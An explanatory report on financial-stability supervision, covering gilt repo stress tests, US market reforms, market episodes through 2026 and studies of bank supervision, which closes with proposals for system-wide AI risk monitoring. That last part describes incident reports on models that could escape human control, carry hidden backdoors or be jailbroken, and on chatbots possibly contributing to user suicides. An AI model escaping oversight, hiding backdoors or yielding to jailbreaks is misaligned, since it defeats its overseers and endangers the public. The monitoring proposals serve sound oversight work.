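The exercise used firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash against gilts than they were borrowing. By the time the Bank of England published the results, hedge funds had become net borrowers of about £50 billion, mostly for two weeks or less. The Bank estimated that if banks cut their lending to these funds by 10%, the funds might sell up to £5 billion of gilts. That would more than double the sales in the exercise and use up the banks' remaining willingness to buy.

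The Financial Express' *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending* reports that the borrowing continued to grow, reaching a record of nearly £100 billion in November 2025, most of it by a small number of mainly American-managed funds. Hedgeweek's *European bond market turmoil places hedge funds under scrutiny* reports that it was £85 billion by October 2026. At that level, a 10% cut in lending could lead to sales of up to £8.5 billion by the Bank's method.

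The Bank does not present the results as a forecast and acknowledges other limits. Firms reported what they expected to do, but bank managers might be more cautious in a real crisis. The sample favoured large firms, and the scenario was too short for banks to suffer heavy losses on ordinary loans. Some firms started with larger buffers than the rules required, and might let them shrink as memories of recent crises fade.

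The exercise still corrected the main mistakes of the 2018 assessment. It covered repo and pooled LDI funds, and it allowed for the effect of firms' own sales on prices. Its weakness is that its two largest shocks were modelled on the crises of 2020 and 2022. It is better evidence about which firms depend on which than about how large the next losses will be, and these dependencies probably change more slowly than firms' positions.

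### From the repo finding to a proposal

A haircut is the gap between a bond's value and what a repo lender will lend against it. With a zero haircut, a fund can buy gilts entirely with borrowed money. At a December 2025 press conference, officials linked the exercise's finding on repo to their work on zero haircuts and very short loans (Bank of England, *FSR press conference transcript*, 2025).

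The Bank had published a discussion paper on the subject that September, suggesting minimum haircuts and sending more gilt repo through clearing houses. City AM's *Bank of England gilt shake-up would ‘concentrate risks’ in market meltdown* reported that most respondents opposed minimum haircuts, which bond traders said would raise their costs and reduce demand for British government bonds. They also warned that more clearing could drain cash from firms in a crisis.

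In her May 2026 Bank of England speech, *Gilt edged resilience*, Sarah Breeden, by then a deputy governor, replied that "doing nothing is not an option". The hedge funds' trade body, the Alternative Investment Management Association, says the Bank will publish an update, including any proposals, in early 2027. That would be more than two years after the Bank published the finding. The Bank can regulate the lending banks and get data from them, so the delay has another cause. The Bank has to weigh higher costs, which the government and investors would certainly face, against protection from a crisis that may not come.

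### The second exercise, on private markets

In December 2025 the Bank of England launched another system-wide exercise, on private markets, which finance businesses through investment funds and long-term loans instead of publicly traded shares and bonds. Private equity and private credit grew from around $3 trillion to about $11 trillion worldwide in a decade. The Bank wants to know whether the banks and non-banks active in these markets could worsen a downturn by reacting to one another.

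Forty-six firms agreed to take part in the Bank of England's stress test of private markets, according to The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026). On 19 June 2026, the Bank sent them a scenario that its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes as a severe global recession lasting five years. A ten-day scenario would be of little use because private loans seldom trade and a struggling company may take years to default. The final report is due in 2027.

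The Bank is also considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

### More data, later than planned

The United States filled one of the gaps exposed in March 2020. In December 2024, the Office of Financial Research began collecting details of repo loans that do not pass through a clearing house, which probably include most hedge fund borrowing.

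Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has also required advisers to large hedge funds to report within 72 hours if a fund suffers extreme losses or cannot meet a margin call. The rule does not apply to family offices, so it would not have covered Archegos. It would also have been too slow, because Archegos went from having more than enough margin at Credit Suisse to default in three days.

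In February 2024 the regulators adopted a longer version of Form PF, with more detail on funds' borrowing and exposures. By September 2025 they had postponed its start three times, from March 2025 to October 2026. They said they wanted to review the requirements and that firms needed more time to prepare.

The SEC abandoned its most direct response to Archegos. In December 2021 it had proposed that investors with very large positions in certain swaps disclose them publicly by the next working day. Firms objected that this would reveal their trading strategies. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others, and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to pursue the subject again. Regulators now receive reports of individual swaps on American shares, but public disclosure would have let banks see a client's positions elsewhere without waiting for a supervisor to add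 up the trades and call them.

### Larger buffers and less fragile funding

LDI funds have changed the most. The FPC's recommendation led to British guidance and to requirements in Ireland and Luxembourg, where many of the funds are based. The Bank of England says funds should now be able to withstand a rise in yields of around 2.5 percentage points, almost twice the rise that overwhelmed them in 2022, and that many hold larger buffers than this requires. Pension schemes should also be able to deliver collateral within five days. This matters as much as the size of the buffer, because in 2022 most schemes had the assets but could not deliver them in time. The pension liabilities that schemes hedge through LDI fell from about £1.4 trillion at the end of 2021 to about £600 billion two years later, and the funds' leverage also fell.

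In 2023 the SEC removed a rule that may have sped up withdrawals from American money market funds in March 2020. The rule had let funds block withdrawals when their easily sold assets fell below 30% of total assets. Funds must now hold at least 50% in such assets. Prime funds for institutions must instead charge departing investors a fee on days of heavy withdrawals, so that those who leave early bear more of the cost.

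Also in 2023, the SEC decided to require most trades in Treasuries and most Treasury repo to go through a clearing house. This should reduce what dealers hold on their balance sheets, because a clearing house can cancel their purchases against their sales. It should also prevent lenders from competing for hedge funds' business by asking for no margin. In February 2025 the SEC postponed both deadlines by a year, to the end of 2026 for purchases and sales and the middle of 2027 for repo, saying that firms needed more time to test their systems.

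In November 2025 American regulators eased a leverage limit on the largest banks, arguing that it discouraged them from dealing in Treasuries. The change responds to a problem seen in March 2020, when dealers ran out of balance-sheet room for bonds, but it also reduces the capital that protects those banks against losses.

The Financial Stability Board issued nine recommendations on non-banks' leverage in July 2025. It asked governments to collect better data and to consider measures such as minimum haircuts, central clearing and limits on leverage, but left the choice to each country.

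### A faster rescue

In 2022 the Bank of England had to design a rescue overnight, and it had to change its operations before it could buy index-linked gilts. It has since created a facility that lends cash against gilts to pension schemes, LDI funds and insurers when the gilt market is in severe trouble. Firms could apply to join from January 2025.

When the Bank lends against gilts instead of buying them, the borrower does not have to sell at the bottom of the market, and the Bank's support ends when the loan is repaid. But a loan helps only firms that have gilts and lack cash. It would not save an LDI fund whose debts exceed its assets, and hedge funds, now among the largest borrowers in gilt repo, are not eligible. Firms may also hold less cash of their own if they expect the Bank to lend to them. The new buffer requirement limits that risk for LDI funds, but the Bank notes that other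 non-banks' buffers are often voluntary.

The Federal Reserve has offered overnight repo to dealers and banks as a permanent facility since July 2021. This helps a dealer that is short of cash, but not one that already holds too many bonds, as dealers did in March 2020.

### Fewer supervisors and a higher bar for designation

In October 2025 Michelle Bowman told Federal Reserve staff that the Board's supervision division would shrink by about 30% by the end of 2026, from roughly 500 people to 350. She wanted fewer layers of management and faster decisions, and told supervisors to focus on serious financial risks instead of procedures and paperwork.

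The record at SVB partly supports this, since examiners did not enforce the liquidity rule despite extra hours and a long list of findings. But the Washington surveillance team recognised the danger in SVB's bonds, so whether the cut helps depends on who leaves. A smaller division could enforce rules more quickly but be worse at comparing banks across the country.

FSOC's 2026 proposal to raise the threshold for designating non-banks also follows from a change in the council's aims. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary and FSOC's chair, argued in December 2025 that past efforts to protect the financial system had often produced burdensome rules, and that the council should treat economic growth as part of financial stability. No non-bank is currently designated, so the proposal would not release any firm from supervision, but it would weaken the threat of designation, which had some effect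 on GE Capital.

### August 2024: the yen carry trade

By the summer of 2024 many investors had borrowed yen at very low interest rates and bought assets with higher returns elsewhere, a strategy called a carry trade. A fund that borrowed ¥160 million in early July got about $1 million for it. The yen rose sharply after an increase in Japanese interest rates and weak American employment figures, and by 5 August the fund needed about $1.1 million to repay the same loan. A leveraged fund facing a loss of that size has to sell assets. Japanese shares fell by more than 12% on 5 August, their worst one-day fall since 1987.

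Japanese shares regained about 10% the next day. On 7 August, a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan said that the bank would not raise rates again while markets were unstable. No central bank had to buy assets.

Officials had often warned in general terms that calm markets encourage investors to borrow too much. But they did not know how large the carry trade was or who was in it, and nobody had acted to reduce the risk it posed. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later put it at roughly ¥40 trillion, or $250 billion, and stressed how incomplete the data were. The damage was limited because the shock was brief and few lenders cut off their clients.

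### April 2025: Treasuries fall again

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced high tariffs on most imports into the United States. Share prices fell, and investors at first bought Treasuries, as they had in early March 2020. Then Treasury prices fell too, and the ten-year yield rose by about half a percentage point in the week to 11 April, the largest weekly rise since 2001.

Hedge funds made this worse, but the basis trade was not the main problem. Many funds had bought Treasuries with borrowed money and hedged them with interest rate swaps, expecting Treasuries to gain relative to the swaps when regulators eased banks' leverage limits. Treasuries lost value relative to the swaps instead, and the funds quickly cut their positions. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York official said the following month that the basis trade had stayed largely intact and that repo lending had continued. This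 was an important difference from 2020 because the basis trade had grown much larger since then.

On 9 April, Trump suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days and said he had been watching the bond market. Shares rose sharply, and pressure on Treasuries eased over the following weeks. The Federal Reserve did not make emergency purchases.

The authorities had repeatedly flagged hedge funds' leverage in Treasuries since 2020 and had a rough idea of its size. They had also acted, but the most important measure, central clearing, was not yet in effect because the SEC had postponed it less than two months before the shock. The market got through without a rescue, but this is weak evidence that it had become sturdier, because the government could remove the shock by changing its own policy, which it could not do with a pandemic.

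### Autumn 2025: the same collateral, pledged more than once

In September 2025, two American companies that depended heavily on borrowing collapsed. Tricolor sold used cars to people with poor credit and financed the purchases. First Brands made car parts and owed more than $10 billion. Prosecutors later accused executives at both companies of pledging the same collateral to more than one lender.

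This resembled Archegos in that each lender could see only its own dealings with the borrower. A lender that checks its own paperwork cannot tell that another lender has a claim on the same invoices or car loans. If a company borrows $80 million from each of two lenders against the same $100 million of invoices, each lender thinks it has a $20 million cushion, but together they are owed $160 million and are $60 million short. Only someone who can compare the lenders' records will notice the shortfall.

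Several banks and funds lost money, and JPMorgan alone lost about $170 million on Tricolor. In October two regional banks disclosed problems with other loans involving alleged fraud, and an index of regional bank shares fell by more than 6% in a day. The shares recovered when other banks reported no similar losses, and there was no run or rescue.

Officials had warned for some time that private credit was growing fast and was opaque, and the IMF covered it in a chapter of its April 2024 stability report. But they had not identified these companies or this kind of fraud, and a bank could not have used a warning about an entire market to decide which borrower to check. The Bank of England's exercise on private markets began three months after the failures. It may show how lenders would react to many defaults at once, but it will not reveal other claims on a firm's collateral that the firm itself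 does not know about.

### October 2026: the French bond sell-off

In October 2026 investors sold French government bonds heavily. France had a large deficit, a divided parliament, street unrest and a presidential election the next year. The ten-year yield peaked at 5.14% on 22 October, its highest since 2002, according to BNN Bloomberg's *French bond selloff eases as country spared ratings downgrade* (2026). EconoTimes' *French Bond Premium Over Germany Reaches 167 Basis Points Before ECB Decision* (2026) reports that the gap between French and German yields grew from 0.92 percentage points at the European Central Bank's September meeting to 1.67 points.

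This time the authorities had identified the weakness and partly measured it. The European Central Bank estimates that hedge funds now account for more than half of trading in European government bonds, up from 30% in 2020, according to Hedgeweek's *ECB warns hedge funds could amplify European sovereign debt volatility*. Traditional buyers such as pension funds and central banks have withdrawn, so governments now rely on investors who may leave quickly. The article also reports that five large firms do a substantial share of the trading.

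The funds' contribution is less certain. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) cites market intelligence suggesting that hedge funds added to the rise in French yields by cutting their leverage. The hedge fund industry objects that such claims rest on anecdotes, and nobody has yet published a comparison of individual bonds like the one that measured forced selling in Britain in 2022. Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off* reports that short-term funding in France stayed largely stable. If so, the funds were probably selling to limit their losses rather than because lenders had cut them off, which would help explain why the selling did not continue to trigger further sales for longer.

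The sell-off paused on 26 October. BNN Bloomberg reported that Moody's had unexpectedly left France's credit rating unchanged the previous Friday, the weekend's protests had been calmer and oil prices had slipped. Some long-term investors had already begun buying. The gap between French and German yields had narrowed somewhat by mid-November, and the Bank of England found that little of the trouble had spread to gilts.

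France's budget problems and the leverage both remain. In November, more than six years after the dash for cash, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) still called for rules on non-banks to take account of the whole system.

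## Evidence that supervision works and the bias of studying failures

Governments investigate the banks that fail, not the ones that supervisors steered away from trouble. A history of financial surprises therefore makes supervision look worse than it is. Investigators also know the outcome, so the missed warnings are easy to pick out. Economists have tried to avoid both problems by comparing large numbers of banks, and they generally find that supervision makes banks safer.

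### What inquiries leave out

Since 1991, American law has required an inspector general to review every bank failure that causes a material loss, now defined as more than $50 million, to the deposit insurance fund. No law requires a review when supervisors persuade a bank to correct its problems before it fails, and their files on such a bank normally stay confidential. Tarullo notes that the official reports on SVB, Signature and First Republic gave outsiders essentially their first look at the supervision of larger banks.

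Studying only failures creates selection bias. Suppose 50 banks are heading for trouble. Good supervisors fix 45 of them and five fail, while poor supervisors fix only ten and 40 fail. In both cases, every inquiry describes a bank that supervisors did not save. In practice, nobody knows how many banks were in danger, so the number of failures can't distinguish good supervisors from poor ones.

Hindsight bias affects how investigators read the files. SVB's 31 open findings look damning now, but a fair test would also count the banks that had as many findings and survived. Tarullo adds that the reports contain very little about what supervisors said to one another. A reader often can't tell whether somebody raised the right concern and was overruled by superiors. An agency may also prefer to shield some offices from criticism or direct it at others.

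A post on Liberty Street Economics (2016), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argues that a single failure reveals almost nothing about the supervisors, because a prudent bank with attentive supervisors can still fail through bad luck. In an invented example, a severe shock destroys 2% of 950 careful banks and 20% of 50 reckless ones. That makes 19 careful banks and 10 reckless ones, so about two-thirds of the failed banks were careful, even though a reckless bank was ten times as likely to fail.

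Hindsight is less of a problem when investigators rely on rules and documents that existed beforehand. SVB's shortage of cash broke a rule already in force, and the Bank of England wrote in 2018 that its test of non-banks left out repo. The evidence that regulators could have spotted Archegos is weaker, because the analysts who found it in the trade reports already knew its name. All four episodes attracted attention because they surprised officials, so they can show how monitoring fails but not how often. A collection of failure reports would leave out banks' resilience in March 2020, for example.

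### Banks that get more attention

Simply comparing closely supervised banks with the rest would be misleading, because supervisors spend the most time on banks that are already in trouble. Researchers need to study banks that get extra attention for some other reason.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses the structure of the Federal Reserve to compare similar banks that receive different amounts of supervision. Each of the Fed's 12 districts has its own supervisors, who concentrate on the largest local banks. A bank that ranks third in one district may therefore get more attention than an equally large bank that ranks tenth in another. According to a second 2016 post on Liberty Street Economics, about an early version of the study, a district's five largest banks received 15–50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size that ranked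 lower in their own districts.

Hirtle and colleagues matched the most prominent banks in each district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks in other districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile earnings, and industry downturns affected them less. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. However, matching can only remove differences that show up in the data, and a district's most prominent banks may also be under more pressure from investors or the local press.

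Closures of supervisory offices provide a different test of whether supervision works. *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, studies 11 offices that American regulators closed between 2004 and 2011. These offices had sent examiners to supervise small local banks, and after each closure a more distant office took over. The paper compares the affected banks with others in the same counties that were supervised by a different office, so both groups faced the same local economy.

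The affected banks increased their lending by 6–10%, with much of the growth in commercial property loans, which regulators consider especially risky. Their Z-score, a measure of how far profits could fall before a bank became insolvent, worsened by 19–32% of its average. The changes began in the year of the closure. They were larger where the new office was much farther away, and banks with only a small increase in distance showed no clear change. This suggests that distance mattered, not just the disruption of a handover.

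Six of the offices closed before the financial crisis. The banks they had supervised were about 5 percentage points more likely to fail in 2008–09 than the comparison banks. Yet in the strictest comparison, the two groups' capital ratios were no different, so the extra risk was not visible in the figures the banks reported. Lim and colleagues also found that banks whose office had closed were slower to set money aside for bad loans and paid out more in dividends. The study's main weakness is that the researchers could not see which office supervised each bank, so they assumed it was the nearest one. The results held up among the banks where that assumption was most likely to be wrong.

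Other research also suggests that supervision works. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* reports that banks borrowed more, lent more and paid out more cash after one regulator closed field offices. In 1983 the regulator of savings banks in one region moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the examiners quit. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, the region's savings banks then took more risk than savings banks elsewhere and commercial banks nearby. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, gives a likely reason. It reports that supervisors' ratings largely reflect public data, but that examiners add information of their own, especially when they visit in person or work nearby.

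Supervisors are not always more effective when they are closer to the banks they oversee. In 2014 the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of about 130 of the most important banks. Studies cited by Lim and colleagues found that these banks then cut their lending and leverage compared with banks that stayed under national supervisors. Local knowledge probably matters less for a large international bank, and a distant supervisor may find it easier to be strict.

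### Choosing where to look and when to close a bank

Supervisors who spend more time on one bank have less for others. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2022) uses the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors to model this trade-off. It too finds that supervision significantly affects how risky banks are. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved staff towards the largest banks, which, according to the model, raised the average risk across all banks. The staff report version adds that staff were stretched around the financial crisis and that such staffing limits have large effects.

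The shift may still have been sensible, because the failure of a very large bank does more damage. But a policy can reduce average risk across banks while increasing risk to the system, or the reverse. The case for the shift also depends on officials knowing which banks matter to the system, and they misjudged SVB.

Supervisors seem to be good at recognising individual banks in trouble. The October 2025 version of *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) reports that they anticipate most failures with high accuracy. This is less impressive because supervisors usually decide when a failing bank closes, and they can predict their own decisions better than other people's. The revised abstract no longer includes the claim about accuracy and emphasises the supervisors' role in failures.

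To measure that part, Correia and colleagues used differences in supervisors' strictness during the financial crisis that were unrelated to the banks' condition. Stricter supervisors made banks admit more losses and closed them sooner and more often. This saved the deposit insurance fund money, but it could also reduce lending. A strict supervisor may therefore have more failures on record than a lenient one, so a count of failures is a poor measure of how well they supervise.

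### Safer banks are not the same as foresight

These studies are good evidence that supervision makes individual banks safer. They are much weaker evidence that supervisors can detect a danger to the whole system, because comparing one bank with another removes whatever affects both. For example, a housing boom that endangered every bank in a county would not show up in a comparison between those banks.

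The measures also miss some dangers. Unpaid loans and earnings volatility would have shown little of SVB's unrecognised bond losses.

Stress tests have a similar record. Kok, Müller and colleagues examined the 2016 European stress test in a 2021 European Central Bank working paper. Banks that took part later reduced their credit risk relative to banks that did not, and the effect was stronger where supervisors had questioned a bank more intensively. Higher capital charges and the publication of results had no similar effect. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the questioning, and it does not show that the test predicted losses correctly.

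System-wide warnings are harder to evaluate well. In 2011 the International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office reviewed what the Fund had said about financial risks between 2004 and 2007 and found few clear warnings of the coming crisis. The Fund's stability reports had mentioned many of the weaknesses, but only in general terms and without estimating their size. Their overall message was optimistic. The evaluators blamed groupthink, a belief that large rich economies were unlikely to have a major crisis, and weak incentives to voice contrary views. This review also began with a known disaster, but it covered several years of the Fund's published work rather than the file on one failed bank.

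When no crisis follows a warning, it is hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or whether it worked. In September 2022 the European Systemic Risk Board issued a general warning about the European Union's financial system and urged banks and authorities to prepare for severe scenarios. The EU's banks came through the panic of March 2023 without a major failure. The warning may have helped, or the danger may have been smaller than the Board feared. The Board also sent warnings about housing to eight countries in 2016, and these can be compared with countries that received none. But the Board chose those eight because it was most worried about their housing markets, so the comparison is biased in the same way as when supervisors spend more time on troubled banks.

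### Why supervision may keep failing

Supervision can work on average and still fail when it matters most. Tarullo expects this even under leaders who favour strict supervision, and he gives several reasons.

His argument starts from the fact that nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, the way an inspector can measure pollution. Regulators therefore have to set rules for substitutes such as capital, and banks adapt to those rules. Early international capital rules, for example, required no capital for promises to lend that lasted up to a year, so banks made many promises that lasted just under a year. Supervisors are there to notice when a bank obeys the rules but defeats their purpose.

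Outsiders cannot see most of a bank's risks or tell whether supervisors have missed them. A bank that finds its supervisors too harsh can complain to their superiors or to Congress, but hardly anyone complains that supervisors are too lenient, because most voters want credit and most depositors are insured. When the American banking agencies proposed guidance in January 2006 to restrain commercial property lending, members of Congress from both parties objected that it would harm growth. Over the next few years more than 500 banks failed, many with heavy losses on such loans.

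Examiners also have reasons not to raise a concern with their superiors. If superiors reject it, the examiner loses standing with colleagues, and the bank may stop listening to the examiner. Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether the prospect of a critical inquiry after a bank failure outweighs these risks. They generally replied that a bank failure was a remote possibility, while displeasing their superiors would have immediate consequences.

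Strict leaders can unintentionally make this worse. They see dangers across many banks and send examiners a list of priorities. An examiner who works through the list has a defence if the bank later fails, but one who skips an item to pursue a suspicion of their own does not. Each item added to the list leaves examiners less time to use their own judgement. Supervision can then be too harsh and too lenient at once, because examiners may write up minor faults in areas on the list while missing a serious problem that is not on it.

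This fits what happened at SVB, but there is less evidence about how often it happens. Tarullo points out that three sizeable American banks failed within a few months. However, he accepts that First Republic might have survived if the other two had not failed, so the three cases were not independent. His better argument is that similar criticisms followed the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and the crisis of 2007–2009. Three waves of failure in about forty years show that the weaknesses recur, but not how many failures would be too many, and he agrees that supervision strict enough to prevent every failure would choke off lending.

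### Could AI help supervisors?

Tarullo doubts the usual remedies. Rules strict enough to replace supervisors would reduce lending or push it towards non-banks. Bonuses linked to the market price of a bank's shares and bonds would not work well, because investors cannot see the risks that supervisors are supposed to find. The Federal Reserve supervises the eight American banks that matter most to the global financial system through committees that bring together specialists and let staff raise concerns informally. It could not find enough skilled people to do this for thousands of banks.

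He considers AI the most promising option, though he calls its benefits speculative. An agency's own model would analyse banks' reports, confidential examination files and market data, and flag anything unusual. Supervisors would have to investigate each flag and record what they decided, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. The model could cover far more material than the staff can, and career concerns would not affect what it flags. At first it would only supplement the normal examination programme.

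The best reply to Tarullo comes from his own account of SVB, in which a model used by Federal Reserve staff in Washington had already pointed to a possible liquidity problem at the bank and nobody followed up. A better model would have sent another warning to people who had the same reasons to wait. The written record is meant to solve this, but Tarullo acknowledges that agencies could require one without AI, and after the 2023 failures Congress's auditors proposed a clearer process for escalating concerns. Supervisors could also come to treat a steady supply of flags as one more checklist. And a model that learns from past disasters has few examples, which is Danielsson and Uthemann's objection to predicting systemic crises.

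The reply is weaker where the problem is a shortage of time or expertise. Research on supervisory hours and office closures suggests that more scrutiny makes ordinary banks safer, so cheaper analysis could help the many small and medium-sized banks that get little attention now. Such analysis would have helped less at SVB in late 2022, when supervisors already knew the bank was breaking a liquidity rule.

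## Proposals for a system-wide AI monitor

In 2026 several people proposed overseeing AI through institutions modeled on those in finance. The most detailed plan, by the researcher Pranav Mehta, borrows the buffers and risk measures of bank regulation. Canada's government wants an AI counterpart to the Financial Stability Board, and the head of Google DeepMind wants a counterpart to the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Some AI firms must already report serious incidents, but hardly anyone has the job of combining the reports.

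### Risks that no single firm can see

An aggregate AI risk is one that developers (firms that build models) and deployers (firms that use them in products or services) cannot recognise from their own records. It arises either when many small harms add up to a serious one or when a fault in one model affects many products built on it.

An increase in suicides among chatbot users can be too small for any one firm to notice but clear when cases are added up across firms. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes news reports of people, often teenagers, who took their own lives after confiding in chatbots. A firm that learns of such a death usually can't tell whether its chatbot contributed. Suppose 200 firms run chatbots, and each would expect five suicides a year among its users even if the chatbots had no effect. If the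 chatbots raise the number by a fifth, each firm will have about six. Chance alone often moves a count of five up or down by two, so no firm would notice the increase. Together, the firms would have about 1,200 deaths instead of 1,000, and chance typically moves a count that large by only about 32. Someone who added up the cases would see the increase, as long as they knew how many deaths to expect.

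*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) illustrates shared faults with the example of a leading language model whose biased outputs spread to hiring, lending and content moderation. Suppose five employers buy screening software from five vendors, and each product wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the products make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 1 in 100,000. If all five run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 10. An inspector who checked the employers one at a time would find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

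Hacker and his co-authors also describe risks from separate models that fail in the same way, for example because their developers used similar training data, and from models built into large platforms or public institutions. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for tying "systemic risk" to the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A smaller model that many hospitals or banks rely on could do more damage than a larger one with few users, and a monitor that followed the Act's definition might overlook the smaller one.

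### Mehta's plan for reports and prepared responses

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a "macro-prudential early warning and response system" (MEWRS). It would cover the AI systems that developers use internally for research, testing and production, but not the products they release. Mehta starts there because developers often use their most capable models internally first, some regulation already covers released products, and few laws apply to purely internal tools. California is a partial exception, since its 2025 law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

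This scope leaves out both the chatbots and the hiring software in the examples above. Mehta suggests extending the system to released products later.

The first half of the plan adapts a 2024 proposal by the Federation of American Scientists. Developers' own testers, outside contractors, independent researchers and government evaluators would send standard reports to a government clearing house. The reports would cover four kinds of problem:

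- capabilities that could help with cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or persuasion
- signs that a model could escape human control
- thefts of models and other security breaches
- failures of alignment, such as a hidden backdoor in a model

The clearing house would sort the reports by severity and look for links between them. For example, it would issue an alert if the same kind of jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) worked on two developers' systems within one reporting period, or if several developers crossed the same danger threshold at about the same time. It would also track what developers have in common, such as training data, cloud providers, testing tools and staff who move between them. A single developer could not see most of these patterns.

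It would then pass each report to one of four expert groups, for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. The experts would be independent of the developer that sent the report. Each group would have a response ready, such as cutting a system off from the network or withdrawing people's access to it. The most serious cases would go to the National Security Council.

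A prepared response would help with one weakness at Silicon Valley Bank, where officials were still drafting an enforcement agreement after seven months. But somebody would also need the authority to carry out the response. In the American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, would receive the reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would do the technical work. Mehta acknowledges that neither agency can currently require developers to report incidents, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot.

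### Buffers that tighten as capability grows

The second half of the plan is modelled on bank capital rules, under which riskier assets require more capital. A riskier AI system would need stricter controls and more testing. The main measure of risk is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), a rough estimate of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model. *A* is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. *R* is the model's reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect, where 1 is the reach of the most widely used model.

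Mehta works through an invented example, Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a large developer. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It can use many tools and work on long tasks, but can't release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Few people use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds other systems, so its reach is 0.15. This gives:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

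The developer has not fully disclosed which tools Model X can use, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85. Its reach could be as high as 0.25. Mehta bases the buffer on these upper limits, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it only because of the uncertainty. A developer that discloses less therefore faces stricter controls.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how much time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Mehta multiplies each team's hours by one weight for its independence and another for its access to the model:

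| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires at least 1,000 weighted hours. The developer's own team would meet that minimum on its own if its hours counted in full. The government institute's hours count for less than half because it has only limited access, so the developer could improve its score by giving the institute more access.

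The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely when testers put it under pressure. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

As a result, the developer would have to isolate the model from most of the network and stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit. The developer also could not give the model more users or tools, and would have to arrange another independent evaluation. Mehta's weights and thresholds are only illustrative.

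Developers whose failure would endanger the whole industry would face stricter rules on all their systems, as the largest international banks do. Officials would use a Capability Surge Index to help decide when to tighten the rules for everyone. It would track how fast these developers' combined ECAR has been rising, along with results on tests of dangerous capabilities and autonomous work. Officials would have to explain publicly how they responded to the index, but would still use their own judgement, as bank regulators do with the credit-to-GDP gap. When progress slowed, they would relax the controls. Mehta thinks rules that visibly loosen in quiet periods are more likely to survive changes of government.

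The formula does not suit an index of how fast the industry is advancing very well, because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems, and so can't show growth across the whole industry. If every developer doubled the autonomy of its models, the most autonomous one would still score 1 and a model half as autonomous would still score 0.5, so their combined ECAR would stay the same. Mehta, by contrast, considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry. The tests of autonomous work might partly make up for this flaw in the index.

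ECAR also gives small models low scores however widely people use them. Even with the highest possible autonomy and reach, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train can't score more than 10²⁴, which is a fiftieth of the threshold for the strictest tier. The objection Hacker and his co-authors make to the AI Act's compute threshold applies here too.

Developers would have a reason to choose flattering assumptions, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its deposits. Mehta's solution is based on the latest international bank rules, under which a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. AI developers would likewise have to publish an ECAR calculated by a standard method next to their own, and outside auditors could check both. Mehta also worries that a government could use the reports to spy on developers or pressure them, and suggests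 legal limits on how the data is used and a law that expires unless the legislature renews it.

The paper contains no experiments, but Mehta proposes exercises to test the system. In one, an insider tries to steal a model, and in another, capabilities surge at several developers at once. The organisers would measure how long it took to sort the reports and respond. The exercises could show whether the reporting system works, but not whether a high ECAR predicts harm. Greenwood and colleagues could test their red zones against 50 banking crises, but ECAR has no comparable record.

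### Did the banking reforms solve the problem?

Mehta starts from the claim that the post-2008 reforms addressed the problem AI governance now faces. This is largely right for banks, since they withstood the dash for cash and absorbed the losses from Archegos. But leverage grew among non-banks, and the authorities had to step in with rescues in 2020, 2022 and 2023. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready* reports that the Bank of England's governor, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, is still concerned about the effects of a large shock. He pointed to heavy government borrowing, private credit and the high prices of AI investments.

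Mehta also says the reforms addressed the gap between discovering a risk and acting on it, but that gap was central to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank fifteen years after the crisis.

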